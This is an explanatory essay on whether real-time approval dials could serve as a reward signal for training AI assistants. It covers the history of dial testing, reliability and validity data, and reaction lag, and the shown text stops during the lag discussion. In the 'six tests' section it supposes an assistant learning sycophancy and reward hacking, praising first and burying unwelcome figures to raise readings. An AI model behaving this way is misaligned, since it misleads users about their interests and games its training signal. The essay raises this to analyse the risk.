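# Real-time approval dials as a reward signal for training AI assistants

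## What is a valence dial, and what must a training signal do?

A valence dial is a control, such as a knob, slider or pair of buttons, that a person uses to report how good or bad something seems while it is happening. Psychologists use "valence" to mean how positive or negative a reaction is. Radio researchers began collecting such reports from audiences in the late 1930s, and film studios, advertisers and political consultants later did the same. The practice is now called dial testing, real-time response or continuous response measurement, among other names.

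An AI assistant could collect the same reports from the people who talk to it, and its developer could then train it to earn higher readings. There seems to be no published case of a language assistant trained on a continuous dial, so whether this is a sound way to train one has to be inferred. The nearest evidence comes from dial studies of broadcasts and debates, from game-playing programs and robots that learned from live human feedback, and from assistants whose developers used thumbs-up buttons and similar reactions.

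Suppose a user asks a voice assistant whether to leave a salaried job and open a café, and the spoken answer lasts 60 seconds. The first 20 seconds describe what is promising in the plan. The next 20 warn that the user's savings would pay four months of rent and that a new café may well need a year to break even. The last 20 suggest running a weekend stall first. While listening, the user turns a dial that runs from −1 (strong disapproval) through 0 to +1 (strong approval). A computer reads the dial's position once a second, producing a series of 60 numbers called a trace. Say the readings average +0.4 during the promising part, −0.3 during the warning and +0.2 during the suggestion, for an overall average of +0.1. The user liked the warning least, but it is probably the most valuable part to them, and a developer who trains on the trace has to account for this.

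### From buttons to dials

The device goes back to Paul Lazarsfeld, an Austrian social scientist who ran a Rockefeller-funded radio research project in the United States from 1937, and Frank Stanton, a psychologist at the broadcaster CBS. Stanton had already built boxes that recorded whether a household's radio was on. Their Program Analyzer reused the same mechanism, a marker writing on a moving strip of paper, according to *Radio Reception and Theories of Society* (Schmidt, 2006), a seminar paper on the period.

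Tore Hallonquist and Edward Suchman's chapter in Lazarsfeld and Stanton's *Radio Research 1942-1943* (1944) describes how a test ran. Ten listeners at a time sat in a studio, each with a green button in one hand and a red one in the other. They held down green for as long as they liked what they heard, red for as long as they disliked it, and neither when indifferent. Each button moved a pen on the tape. The staff repeated the test with more groups, added up the presses for every six seconds of the programme, and interviewed the listeners with the tape on the wall in front of them.

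Researchers recorded reactions during the broadcast because listeners given questionnaires afterwards could recall only a few parts and gave the ending more weight than the beginning. Stopping the programme to ask questions would have spoiled the listening. Likewise, a rating of the café answer at second 60 may mostly be a rating of the weekend stall.

Dials came soon after the buttons. In 1946 Time's *Cinema* column described the Hopkins Televoting System, a flashlight-like device with a pointer that preview audiences turned anywhere from "Very Dull" to "Like Very Much". According to Breazeale's *Trends and developments in moment to moment research*, an article by an employee of a dial manufacturer, a Hollywood theatre called Preview House opened in 1965 with dials in 200 of its 400 seats, and the pollster Fred Steeper used dials on the Ford–Carter debates of 1976. In June 2007 CNN showed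 the moving average of a panel (the group of people whose readings researchers collect) underneath the candidates in its online broadcast of a primary debate, according to Mitchell's *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot* (2015).

Current practice is fairly settled. *Do touch that dial* (Lawson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to use a continuous scale such as 0 to 100, start everyone at the midpoint, let them practise on an unrelated clip, and ask about only one quality. The computer samples each dial at a fixed interval, such as every second, and the ideal clip lasts between 30 seconds and three minutes. The café answer is well within that range, and its scale is the same with different labels.

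### How human ratings train an assistant

The standard way to train an assistant on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, traces it to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and to Long Ouyang and colleagues, who scaled the recipe up to language models in 2022. In outline:

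1. The developer starts with a policy, the model that determines what the assistant does in each situation. The policy produces two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better answer.
3. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number predicting how well people would like the answer.
4. The policy produces fresh answers and the reward model scores them. The score is the reward, the number that training tries to increase.
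5. An algorithm updates the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the process repeats from the fourth step.

The fitting in step 3 rests on a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the question $x$. The reward model's score is $r_\phi$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one café answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every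 score changes no prediction. We can therefore learn from comparisons which answer was better, but not whether either was good. A dial reading of −0.3, by contrast, is at least intended to be meaningful on its own.

The update in step 5 has a brake on it. In its usual form the developer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

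where the first term is the average reward and the second is a penalty that grows as the policy $\pi_\theta$ drifts away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without it the policy could move towards strange answers of a kind no person ever rated, where the reward model's scores mean very little.

People rate only a small share of the answers used in a training run, and the reward model scores the rest in their place. If the ratings have a consistent bias, the reward model will learn it, and the update will then push the assistant towards it.

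Good comparisons are also slow and expensive to collect, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Much of a dial's appeal is that users could supply readings during ordinary conversations, so the developer would get 60 numbers a minute without paying anyone to compare answers.

### What a dial adds to a thumb or a choice

With only a thumbs-down on the café answer, the developer would not know whether the user objected to the praise, the arithmetic or the stall. The trace shows the dip in the middle 20 seconds. This helps with credit assignment, the task of deciding which earlier words or actions a reward belongs to.

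The gain is much smaller than 60 to 1, though. Maier (2013), in *Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages*, points out that a button springs back when the listener lets go, while a dial stays where it was left. Each dial reading therefore depends partly on the one before. A user who stays content and one who forgets the dial can both produce ten identical readings in a row, and the data don't show which happened.

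Dial readings also come earlier than a thumbs rating or a choice between answers. At second 25, the user has not yet heard about the weekend stall. The ending therefore can't bias the reading by changing how they remember the earlier part, but they are also judging an incomplete argument. After hearing the whole answer, they may decide that the bad news was worth hearing, which the reading at second 25 can't reflect.

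Using a dial also takes more attention than pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, because the user has to rate while listening rather than afterwards. Baggaley (1987), in *Continual Response Measurement*, says that rating on a graded scale involves following the programme, inspecting one's own reaction, and judging how its size compares with the last one. When Baggaley and a colleague gave Newfoundland fishermen four buttons from "good" to "poor", the men mostly used the two at the ends. A second group with only two buttons had no trouble and sometimes held one down for minutes.

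Rating can also keep people from taking in what they are rating. In Maier's experiments with students and a German regional election debate, rating did not harm memory of calm excerpts. When the candidates quarrelled, students who rated remembered less, whether they used dials or buttons, yet they mostly denied that the device had distracted them. The café answer is very different from a heated debate, but its bad news is dense with figures, and a user busy turning the dial down might miss an important one. Giving feedback would then make the advice less useful, and the user might not notice.

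All of this is simpler with speech than with text. A recording plays at the same pace for every listener, so second 25 of the trace can be matched to known words, allowing for the user's reaction time. Readers skim, stop and go back, so without eye tracking, a dial reading taken 25 seconds after the text appears could refer to almost any line. Most conversations with assistants are typed, which is the harder case.

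### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, for example across two halves of a panel, repeated sessions or different devices. Validity is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A dial stuck at +0.3 is perfectly reliable but has no validity, because its reading doesn't change with the rater's approval.

A developer can reduce random noise in the dial readings by averaging over more users, since the errors will tend to cancel. But if users reliably turn the dial down for true but unwelcome news, adding more users will only make the reward model learn that bias more precisely.

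Schmidt describes an early attempt to use the Analyzer in classrooms, in which researchers tried one pair of meanings after another for the red and green buttons, including "understand" against "don't understand" and "important" against "unimportant". The only pair that gave consistent results was "I am getting what I want" against "I am not getting what I want". The buttons therefore couldn't consistently measure whether students understood, which is presumably what the teachers cared about.

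Mitchell distinguishes internal validity, which is whether the device measures what it should within the study, from external validity, which is whether the findings carry over to natural settings. Mitchell found that all 11 studies cited by supporters of CNN's on-screen graphs were of dials in controlled laboratory settings. An assistant's developer would face a similar gap between a panel in a quiet room and a user asking about cafés on the drive to work.

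Hallonquist and Suchman, in Lazarsfeld and Stanton, proposed validating the Analyzer by editing the parts of a programme it had marked as weak and then testing the programme again. If approval rose, they took the method to be valid. Their example was a series that opened with a proclamation in German, which scored −0.40 on a scale from −3.19 to +3.19. The next broadcast opened in English and scored +0.57, and a later one with a shorter announcement and a musical theme scored +0.95. This shows that the readings identified something the producers could change. But listeners used the same buttons to mark the weak parts and to rate the edited versions, so the result doesn't show whether they understood more or got anything out of the programme. For entertainment that may be good enough. Training an assistant on a dial would repeat this procedure at enormous scale, and a rising reading can't be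 the evidence that it works.

### Six tests for a training signal

A dial reading would have to meet six conditions before it made a sound reward.

1. It repeats. Similar users who hear the same café answer should produce roughly the same trace, and so should the same user on another day.
2. A developer can tie it to the words that caused it. People take time to react, so a dip at second 25 may belong to something the assistant said earlier.
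3. It keeps its meaning. A setting of +0.4 should stand for the same degree of approval at second 10 as at second 50, and the same thing in March as in June. Hallonquist and Suchman already saw trouble here: listeners' presses reflected liking during music, interest during news and agreement during discussions.
4. It tracks real benefit. The natural check is a hindsight rating, one that the user gives after seeing how the advice turned out. A year later the café's owner, or the person who wisely never became one, may think very differently about those middle 20 seconds.
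5. It resists manipulation. Anyone who can turn a dial can turn it insincerely, and a competitor or an organized group of users might have reasons to.
6. It still meets the other conditions once a model is training to raise it. An assistant could learn to open with longer praise and to bury the rent figures. That would be sycophancy, telling people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It would also be a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

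A signal can meet the first five conditions in every existing study and still fail the sixth, because those studies measured reactions to material that nobody had optimized to raise the dial's readings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the law as a standard topic in its chapter on RLHF.

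Television producers were doing a slow version of this by the mid-1960s. Time's *Television Panic Buttons* reported that the makers of one CBS comedy had dropped an actress because the line fell whenever she appeared, and that the producers of ABC's *That Girl* had ordered rewrites to suit the graphs. They made only a handful of changes and could still question whether the graph was right. A training run makes thousands of small changes in whatever direction raises the predicted reading, and nobody reviews each one.

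## How reliable are dial readings, and what do they predict?

The average trace of a few dozen people using the same kind of device is often fairly repeatable. An assistant usually has one user, however, and one person's trace is much noisier. Most of the evidence on validity comes from election debates, where a viewer's readings depend heavily on which party the viewer already supported. The readings also predict fairly well which candidate the viewer will name as the winner.

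### Agreement between two halves of a panel

To measure split-half reliability, a researcher averages the traces within each half of the panel and correlates the two averaged traces. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device* (Papastefanou, 2013) collects the early figures, which are very high. Horace Schwerin, an advertising executive, reported 0.89 and 0.93 in 1940. Hallonquist and Suchman reported 0.95 to 0.99 in their 1944 chapter on the Program Analyzer, and a 1947 study by Hallonquist and Peatman gave 0.80 and 0.94.

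These figures need some caution, because Papastefanou doesn't say whether each team split the people or the programme's items in half. Mitchell also points out that Schwerin warned the sample was too small for any of the results to be conclusive. Schwerin added that a programme made of similar items would need a larger panel. This makes sense, because two halves can only agree about ups and downs if the ratings have some. The café answer moves from praise to bad news, so it would probably produce a large shared dip. The same users and dial might show almost no agreement on 60 seconds of even-tempered advice about tax forms.

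A more recent test gave lower numbers. Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, studied three televised debates before German state elections in 2017. Viewers at home used a web app with buttons running from "++" to "−−", and the researchers counted no press as a neutral 0. The first two debates had roughly 260 to 270 participants each, and the third had 173. The researchers split each panel at random into two groups, smoothed each group's average over five seconds, correlated the two averages, and repeated this 1,000 times.

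The median correlations were 0.68 in Schleswig-Holstein, 0.71 in North Rhine-Westphalia and 0.32 in Lower Saxony, where the highest correlation in any of the 1,000 splits was 0.43. Waldvogel and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.6 and concluded that their data failed the test overall. They aren't sure why the correlation was so low in Lower Saxony. Viewers there had to rate the moderators as well as the candidates, and they pressed a button only about once every 38 seconds, compared with every 10 and 16 seconds in the other two states.

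### Agreement between two sessions

When the same person rates the same thing twice, any difference between the ratings can't come from disagreement between people. Surprisingly few studies have tested this. Papastefanou describes one from 1992 in which Boyd and Hughes showed people the same video clips twice, a week apart. The two sets of readings correlated at 0.53 on average, which Boyd and Hughes called low.

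However, participants reported their feelings on the first viewing and the clip's usefulness on the second, so it wasn't a pure repeat. Some of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is presumably the difference between enjoying something and finding it useful, and the study can't separate this from error. If a developer labels an assistant's dial "approval", each user has to choose whether to rate enjoyment or usefulness.

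Baggaley had better results with 96 children aged three to six, who pressed a smile or frown button for each character in a video of cartoons and puppets. Over repeated showings, the four- to six-year-olds responded consistently, while the three-year-olds' answers were doubtful. However, rating a puppet is a very simple task, and the puppet is much the same on a second viewing. But the café user who hears the rent figures again already knows them, so a milder reaction could be accurate.

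### Agreement between laboratories and devices

*Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement* (Maier, Maurer and colleagues, 2007) compared two panels in different laboratories that had rated the second chancellor debate of Germany's 2002 election, one using buttons and the other dials. For each second, the researchers calculated how far each panel favoured one candidate over the other, put both series on a common scale and correlated them. Papastefanou reports a correlation of 0.38 for the whole debate and between 0.46 and 0.69 for particular passages. Maier, in a later review, says the higher correlations came from key moments.

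Researchers disagree about whether the correlations between the two panels are high enough. Maurer and Reinemann, two members of the team, later called them large, but Papastefanou objects that 0.60 is low to moderate by the usual standard for a reliability coefficient. The comparison is probably a tougher test of reliability than it looks, because the panels differed in people, place and device.

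In a University of Hohenheim study, *The “MediaLiveTracker”*, Kercher, Bachl and Vohle (2012) isolated the effect of the input device by randomly assigning people to use an on-screen dial, slider or set of buttons. Each group had about 100 to 120 people, who rated four short videos. The table gives the correlations between the groups' average traces.

| Video | Dial and slider | Button and dial | Button and slider |
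|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against drink-driving | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Appeal against eating meat | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Stuttgart 21, a disputed railway project | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Two political parties, CDU and Die Linke | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Dials and sliders gave almost interchangeable results. Dial and button results agreed moderately on two videos and essentially not at all on the two political ones.

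The likely reason is that a dial records the listener's level of approval at every moment, while a button records only single events. Suppose two listeners react identically to a 20-second passage. Both are indifferent for five seconds, hear something they like at second 6, and stay pleased. One then turns a dial to +0.4 and leaves it there, which produces five zeros followed by fifteen readings of 0.4. The other presses a green button once, which produces a single 1 at second 6 and nineteen zeros. These two traces correlate at only 0.13. If we replace the dial's level with its change from one second to the next, the correlation becomes 1.

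This also helps explain the drink-driving video. Scenes of people having fun lead up to a car crash, which gives everybody an event to react to at the same moment, and the level of approval changes with that event. In a political argument, approval can stay high or low for a long time without any one moment that makes people press a button.

Developers shouldn't combine dial readings and button presses in training data as if they measured the same quantity. Combining readings from the same kind of control on different equipment seems to be less of a problem. Waldvogel and colleagues report that in 2016 Metz and colleagues randomly assigned people to use either an app with a slider or physical dials, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two groups' readings.

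### A steady leaning can look like reliability

Many dial studies also report Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that psychologists use to check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Dial researchers treat each minute, or each speaking turn, as an item. In its simplest form,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two items across people. The correlation is high if viewers who are more positive than others in one minute are also more positive than others in another minute.

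The devices do very well by this measure. Waldvogel and colleagues found alphas above 0.90 for every candidate, including the two in Lower Saxony, where the halves of the panel barely agreed. Papastefanou had small groups of viewers use wristbands with two-button keypads at home and found alphas above 0.9 for two debates, but some as low as 0.68 for a third broadcast.

Alpha is high partly because it rises with the number of items, and debates have many. Waldvogel and colleagues calculate that with one candidate's 42 speaking turns, an average correlation of 0.087 between turns is enough for an alpha of 0.8. They therefore also calculated omega, a related coefficient they consider less sensitive to the number of items, and it was slightly higher than alpha.

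The more serious problem is that alpha measures how consistently people differ from one another, which they can do without responding to what they hear. If one person leaves the dial at +0.6, another leaves it at −0.4, and everyone else also keeps a fixed position, alpha is 1, although the traces contain no information about what anyone heard. If everyone instead reacts to every moment in the same way, apart from small random slips, alpha is close to 0, although these traces would be ideal for finding the good and bad parts of an answer. Waldvogel and colleagues acknowledge that such high consistency could mean that people's readings hardly respond to changes in the debate.

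It helps to split a reading into parts:

$$x_{pt} = \mu + a_p + m_t + d_{pt} + e_{pt}$$

Here $x_{pt}$ is person $p$'s reading at time $t$, and $\mu$ is the average of all readings. The term $a_p$ is the person's steady leaning, $m_t$ is the reaction everybody shares at that moment, and $d_{pt}$ is the reaction only this person has at that moment. The term $e_{pt}$ is error, such as a slip of the hand or a lapse of attention.

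Alpha is high when people differ a lot in their constant leaning, $a_p$. The correlation over time between two halves of a panel is unaffected by constant leanings, and it is high when the panel's shared response, $m_t$, moves a lot. To improve an answer for one user, a developer needs to know $m_t + d_{pt}$, the shared response plus that user's own departure from it at each moment, and neither coefficient measures that.

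### From a panel's average to one user's trace

The Spearman–Brown formula connects the reliability of an average to the reliability of the individual traces in it. If one trace has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ traces has reliability

$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

It has the same form as alpha, with people in place of speaking turns. The formula assumes that the people are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Solving for $r$ gives

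$$r = \frac{R_n}{n - (n-1)\,R_n}$$

If the average of 40 people has a reliability of 0.95, the bottom of Hallonquist and Suchman's range, then one person's trace has a reliability of 0.95 / (40 − 39 × 0.95), or about 0.32. Roughly a third of the movement in that trace is the reaction the panel shares, and the rest is personal reaction and error.

The same calculation gives much lower reliability for the 2017 debates. With the median correlations and half-panel sizes in Waldvogel and colleagues' study, the reliability of one viewer's trace is about 0.02 in each of the first two states and 0.005 in Lower Saxony. Those viewers pressed a button only occasionally, so each trace was mostly zeros, and a dial would probably be more reliable. The next table shows how reliability would grow with the number of people, starting from the 40-person example and from the debates with the higher reliability.

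| People averaged | One trace at 0.32 | One trace at 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |

The formula is only a rough guide because people are not really interchangeable. Waldvogel and colleagues repeated their analysis without young men, who dominated the samples, leaving panels of 81, 68 and 48 viewers. At those sizes, the formula predicts correlations between halves of each panel of about 0.39, 0.39 and 0.12. The actual averages were 0.64, 0.51 and 0.15, so the remaining viewers apparently agreed with each other more than the full panels did.

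The 0.32 may also be less discouraging than it looks, because it measures how well one person's trace stands in for the panel, so personal reactions count as noise. A user may dislike the rent warning because of a bankruptcy in the family. No panel would share that reaction, but it is real, and a good assistant should probably take it into account.

A developer would need repeated readings from the same user to separate personal reactions from error. As an illustration, suppose Boyd and Hughes's 0.53 had come from individuals rating the same clips twice, and the 0.32 applied to those clips too. Then 32% of the movement in one trace would be shared reaction, 21% lasting personal reaction and 47% error. The two figures come from different material, so this split isn't a real estimate. It does show how a user's trace could be more informative about that user than the Spearman–Brown figure suggests,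 while still being about half error.

### Pooling users who each saw a different answer

A dial-testing panel's readings can be averaged second by second because all its members watch the same thing. An assistant's users don't all see the same answer, so having millions of users does not necessarily provide many readings of any one answer. The café user's answer may never appear again word for word, so there may be no other readings to average with that user's reading at second 25.

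By pooling readings across many conversations, a developer can estimate the average effect of any feature that recurs often enough. For example, a reward model could learn how much warnings about money lower the dial. Suppose the true drop is 0.1 and readings of comparable passages vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing 100 passages that contain a warning with 100 that don't gives a standard error of about 0.07, so the drop would be hard to tell from chance. With 10,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.007 and the drop is unmistakable. This assumes one passage per user, since 60 readings from one person carry much less information than 60 independent ones.

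The developer can't use it to tell whether this user's dip at second 25 was a reaction or a slip. It also provides little information about a phrase or argument that occurs only once.

Some users consistently give higher ratings than others, which also distorts comparisons between answers. If a cheerful user who averages +0.6 gets one answer and a grumpy user who averages −0.4 gets another, the first answer has a one-point advantage unrelated to its content. In a panel, these differences cancel out because every member rates everything. With an assistant, the developer would have to collect many traces from each user and subtract that user's average, or randomly assign answer styles across enough users for the differences to average out. Without one of these corrections, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers on topics that cheerful people ask about.

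Averaging also hides real disagreement. Baggaley tested an anti-smoking film on 93 adults, and the 45 smokers, its intended audience, were substantially more negative than the others from an early stage. The panel's average approval still climbed steadily, so someone who saw only the average would have judged the film a success.

In debates, attacks and specific claims split viewers along party lines, while platitudes can win approval from both camps, according to earlier research that Waldvogel and colleagues cite. A reward pooled across users would therefore favour platitudes. A reward model could partly avoid this by predicting readings separately for different kinds of user, but each prediction would rest on fewer people.

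### What traces predict

Debate researchers usually test validity by checking whether readings match party loyalty. Loyalty is known to affect how people see candidates, so a working device should pick it up. The devices do well on this test. Waldvogel and colleagues used each viewer's total ratings of the two candidates to predict whether the viewer supported the Christian Democrats (CDU) or the Social Democrats (SPD). They were right for 79%, 89% and 85% of the viewers held back for testing. The 89% is less impressive than it sounds, because 78% of the held-back viewers in that state were CDU supporters.

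This is reasonable evidence that the buttons measure approval of candidates, but it is much less reassuring for training an assistant. If readings depend strongly on what people believed before they listened, a user who has already decided to open the café will tend to turn the dial up for any answer that agrees, and training will reward agreement over good advice.

Readings also predict how a viewer judges the candidates just after the debate. Waldvogel and colleagues compared each viewer's average reading of a candidate with the viewer's later judgement of that candidate's performance, holding party loyalty constant. On a scale where 1 is a perfect one-to-one relationship, the link was between 0.79 and 0.89 for all six candidates. Once they accounted for the readings, party loyalty had almost no further effect on the judgement.

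Results elsewhere are less consistent. In one of the two studies in the 2007 comparison by Maier and colleagues, readings predicted who viewers thought had won. In the other, they had no significant effect beyond party loyalty, as Papastefanou reports. Maier is more positive in a later review, writing that verdicts corresponded to the readings with both buttons and dials. Both descriptions could be true, since readings can match verdicts without adding anything to what we could predict from a viewer's party alone.

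The results for Papastefanou's own viewers, who rated at home, fall somewhere in between. Each additional green press for the government's candidate raised the odds that a viewer would name that candidate as the winner by about 8%. Preferring the candidate beforehand multiplied the odds by about 39, as much as some 48 extra presses would. The average viewer pressed green for that candidate between 16 and 45 times, depending on the broadcast. Red presses had no detectable effect, but with only 69 observations, the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

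Noisy traces probably predict verdicts so well because the prediction uses the average over a whole debate. Averaging more than an hour of readings removes most of the momentary error and leaves the steady leaning $a_p$ plus the person's overall impression of the evening, which is what an overall verdict should reflect. The strongest validity results therefore concern an overall score, which a thumbs rating at the end would also supply. They don't show that the reading at any particular second is right, though the reason to use a dial is to learn about particular seconds. Even the average is an imperfect guide to the verdict, since viewers seem to give some passages more weight than others, as Maier notes.

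A verdict given minutes later is also only another opinion from the same person. Nobody in these studies checked whether the candidate with the higher readings made more accurate claims.

Even a clear dip can be hard to interpret. Baggaley and a colleague showed Newfoundland high-school students a film made to teach seal hunters better techniques. When a seal was killed on screen, the number of students pressing "good" fell by half. The researchers first attributed this to squeamishness, particularly among the girls. They then found from background questionnaires that the sharpest disapproval came from girls whose fathers hunted seals. These girls approved of the hunt but worried that outsiders who saw the film would think their families barbaric. There were only four girls in this group, which is limited evidence, but the researchers confirmed the explanation with the students the next morning.

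If the same dip had been used to train an assistant, there would have been no questionnaire or meeting the next morning to help interpret it, and the reward model would have learned only that the scene was bad.

### Does rating change the rater?

People who use these devices mostly say that rating is easy. In the Hohenheim study, participants' agreement that it was distracting averaged about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 for all three devices. Maier's students also denied that rating was distracting, but during calm excerpts, the dial users among them reported looking down at the control more often than the button users did, to check that they had chosen the right setting.

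The device can also affect what people think of a video afterwards. For three of the four Hohenheim videos, people gave similar overall ratings whichever device they had used. The exception was the video about the Stuttgart 21 railway project. Among opponents of the project, approval of the video's content averaged 2.1 out of 5 in one group, apparently the one with buttons, and 2.8 and 2.9 in the others. Among supporters, it averaged about 4.2 with every device.

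One result out of four could be chance. If it is real, pressing a disapproval button repeatedly may strengthen an already negative opinion, whereas a dial only needs turning down once. Kercher and colleagues had no group that watched without rating, so the study can't show which of the three groups, if any, ended up with the opinion it would have had without rating.

Dial readings may predict verdicts partly because people want to be consistent. Someone who has spent an hour marking a candidate down may name the other one as the winner for that reason. Papastefanou suspects that laboratory settings encourage this, because participants sit together in a lecture hall with a special task to perform, and offers it as one explanation for why readings predicted verdicts less strongly among viewers at home. The presence of other people may also make those with firm views rate more emphatically.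 An assistant's user is usually alone but can still feel pressure to be consistent. A user who turns the dial down during the rent warning has judged it before hearing the rest of the answer, and may then be slower to accept that the warning was right.

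## How late do readings arrive, and can the delay be corrected?

Dial readings also arrive late. Before turning the dial down, the café user has to notice that the assistant has moved on to the rent, judge what the figures mean for them, and move their hand. The time this takes is the reaction lag. To reward or penalize the right words, a developer has to know roughly how long it is.

### How long people take to react

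Research on emotion recognition has measured the delay in ratings from people who watch recordings of a speaker and continuously rate how the speaker seems to feel. Mariooryad and Busso (2013), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, used recordings of people talking to an operator who played a happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic character. Raters moved a mouse cursor along a scale from −1 to +1 to show how negative or positive the speaker seemed. The researchers picked five moments when a speaker clearly expressed an emotion and checked when each of six raters responded.

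The average lag for valence was 3.45 seconds. In two of the 30 cases, the rater never responded. The other 28 lags ranged from 0.84 to 9.92 seconds, and 24 of them were between one and six seconds. Average lags ranged from 2.6 to 5.3 seconds across raters and from 2.1 to 5.3 seconds across events. For the event with the longest average lag, one rater responded after 1.4 seconds and another after almost ten.

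The median speaking turn in these recordings lasted 2.76 seconds, so a reaction to one turn often showed up during the next. Researchers commonly label a turn with the average of the readings taken during it, so the label can include reactions to earlier speech. If the turn lasts $L$ seconds and the lag is $\tau$ seconds, a share $\tau/L$ of those readings reflects earlier speech, or all of them if $\tau$ is longer than $L$. At the average lag, the label on a turn of median length contains no reaction to that turn.

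The café user's lag could be shorter or longer than this. Rating their own approval should take less time than working out what someone else feels. But Mariooryad and Busso chose unusually clear events, and a sentence about breaking even takes more thought than a facial expression.

### Why people who train robots seem faster

Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents on live feedback assume much shorter lags. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the typical delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Knox and Stone gave the same lower limit earlier in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), which introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with two keys that mean good and bad. They based that limit on a psychologist's measurements of how quickly people respond in visual searches. *Facial Feedback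 for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the same origin for TAMER's model of delay.

In a visual search, people know what they are looking for and only have to decide whether it is there. Someone training a robot to approach a ball has likewise decided what counts as good before the robot moves. Judging takes almost no time in either case, so most of the delay comes from noticing and pressing a button. The café user has to hear enough of the sentence to understand it, and then decide what they think of it. A lag of several seconds is therefore a better assumption for an assistant, although most methods for training on live feedback were designed for a lag of less than one second.

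### From seconds to words

A voice assistant speaking at 150 words a minute says about nine words in 3.45 seconds, so when the dial moves, the listener is reacting to what the assistant said, on average, about nine words earlier.

In Mariooryad and Busso's data, a single rater's lag varied from event to event, with an average standard deviation of 1.93 seconds. Counting back nine words to correct for a 3.45-second lag could therefore be off by about five words either way. Measuring each user's own lag wouldn't help much, because one rater's lags vary almost as much as all 28 lags together, which have a standard deviation of 2.1 seconds. Both standard deviations are rough, since they rest on four or five events per rater.

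We can estimate how often a reading would reach the right target after the developer subtracts the average lag. We assume that the remaining errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.93 seconds, and that the cause of the reading is equally likely to be anywhere in the target.

| Target | Duration | Readings credited to the right target |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.4 seconds | 8% |
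| A 15-word sentence | 6 seconds | 74% |
| One part of the café answer | 20 seconds | 92% |

A developer can thus use a dial to credit sentences, with a fair number of mistakes, but not words.

The developer could also reduce the problem by having the assistant pause between sentences. Knox and Stone think several seconds between actions is enough for people to label each one separately, though they warn that slowing a task down may change its character. The 60-second café answer could hold ten 15-word sentences, so a pause of 3.45 seconds after each would add about 35 seconds. Few users would tolerate that in ordinary conversation, but it might be acceptable in a paid study.

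### What happens if training ignores the lag

The readings in the café trace averaged +0.4, −0.3 and +0.2 over its three parts. Suppose the dial started at 0, the user felt the same way throughout each part, and every reaction came 3.45 seconds late. The first 3.45 seconds of readings in each part would then reflect whatever came before, and the user's actual reactions would have been about +0.48, −0.46 and +0.34. Without a correction, the trace would understate their dislike of the warning by about a third.

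The delay affects shorter passages more. During a six-second sentence, more than half of the readings are reactions to earlier words. If the assistant always follows bad news with a constructive suggestion, much of the disapproval of the news will be recorded during the opening of the suggestion, and the assistant could learn to stop making suggestions.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of delayed feedback on an agent finding its way through a small maze. A simulated observer gave the agent +1 for a step that brought it closer to the goal and −1 for any other step. In the delayed condition, 30% of this feedback arrived at once, 60% arrived one step late and 10% two steps late. An agent that treated all feedback as immediate would have credited 70% of it to the wrong step.

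Adding feedback to the maze's own reward helped the agent learn when the feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed, the agent did no better than one that received no feedback. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can even make feedback harmful, but their maze results show only that the benefit disappeared. The agent could also learn from the reward for reaching the goal. An assistant trained only on a dial would have no second signal, so timing errors would probably do more damage.

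DQN-TAMER, the method introduced in the paper of the same name, learned to predict the feedback separately and assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. That assumption was wrong, but the method still beat the alternatives. So a developer may not need to know the exact distribution of delays, as long as they allow for a realistic range.

### Moving the whole trace

The simplest correction moves every reading back by the same amount. If $x(t)$ is the reading at second $t$, the reaction to the words spoken at second $t$ is

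$$r(t) = x(t+\tau)$$

With $\tau = 3$ seconds, the reading at second 25 counts as a reaction to second 22. Training can happen long after the conversation, so waiting for later readings isn't a problem.

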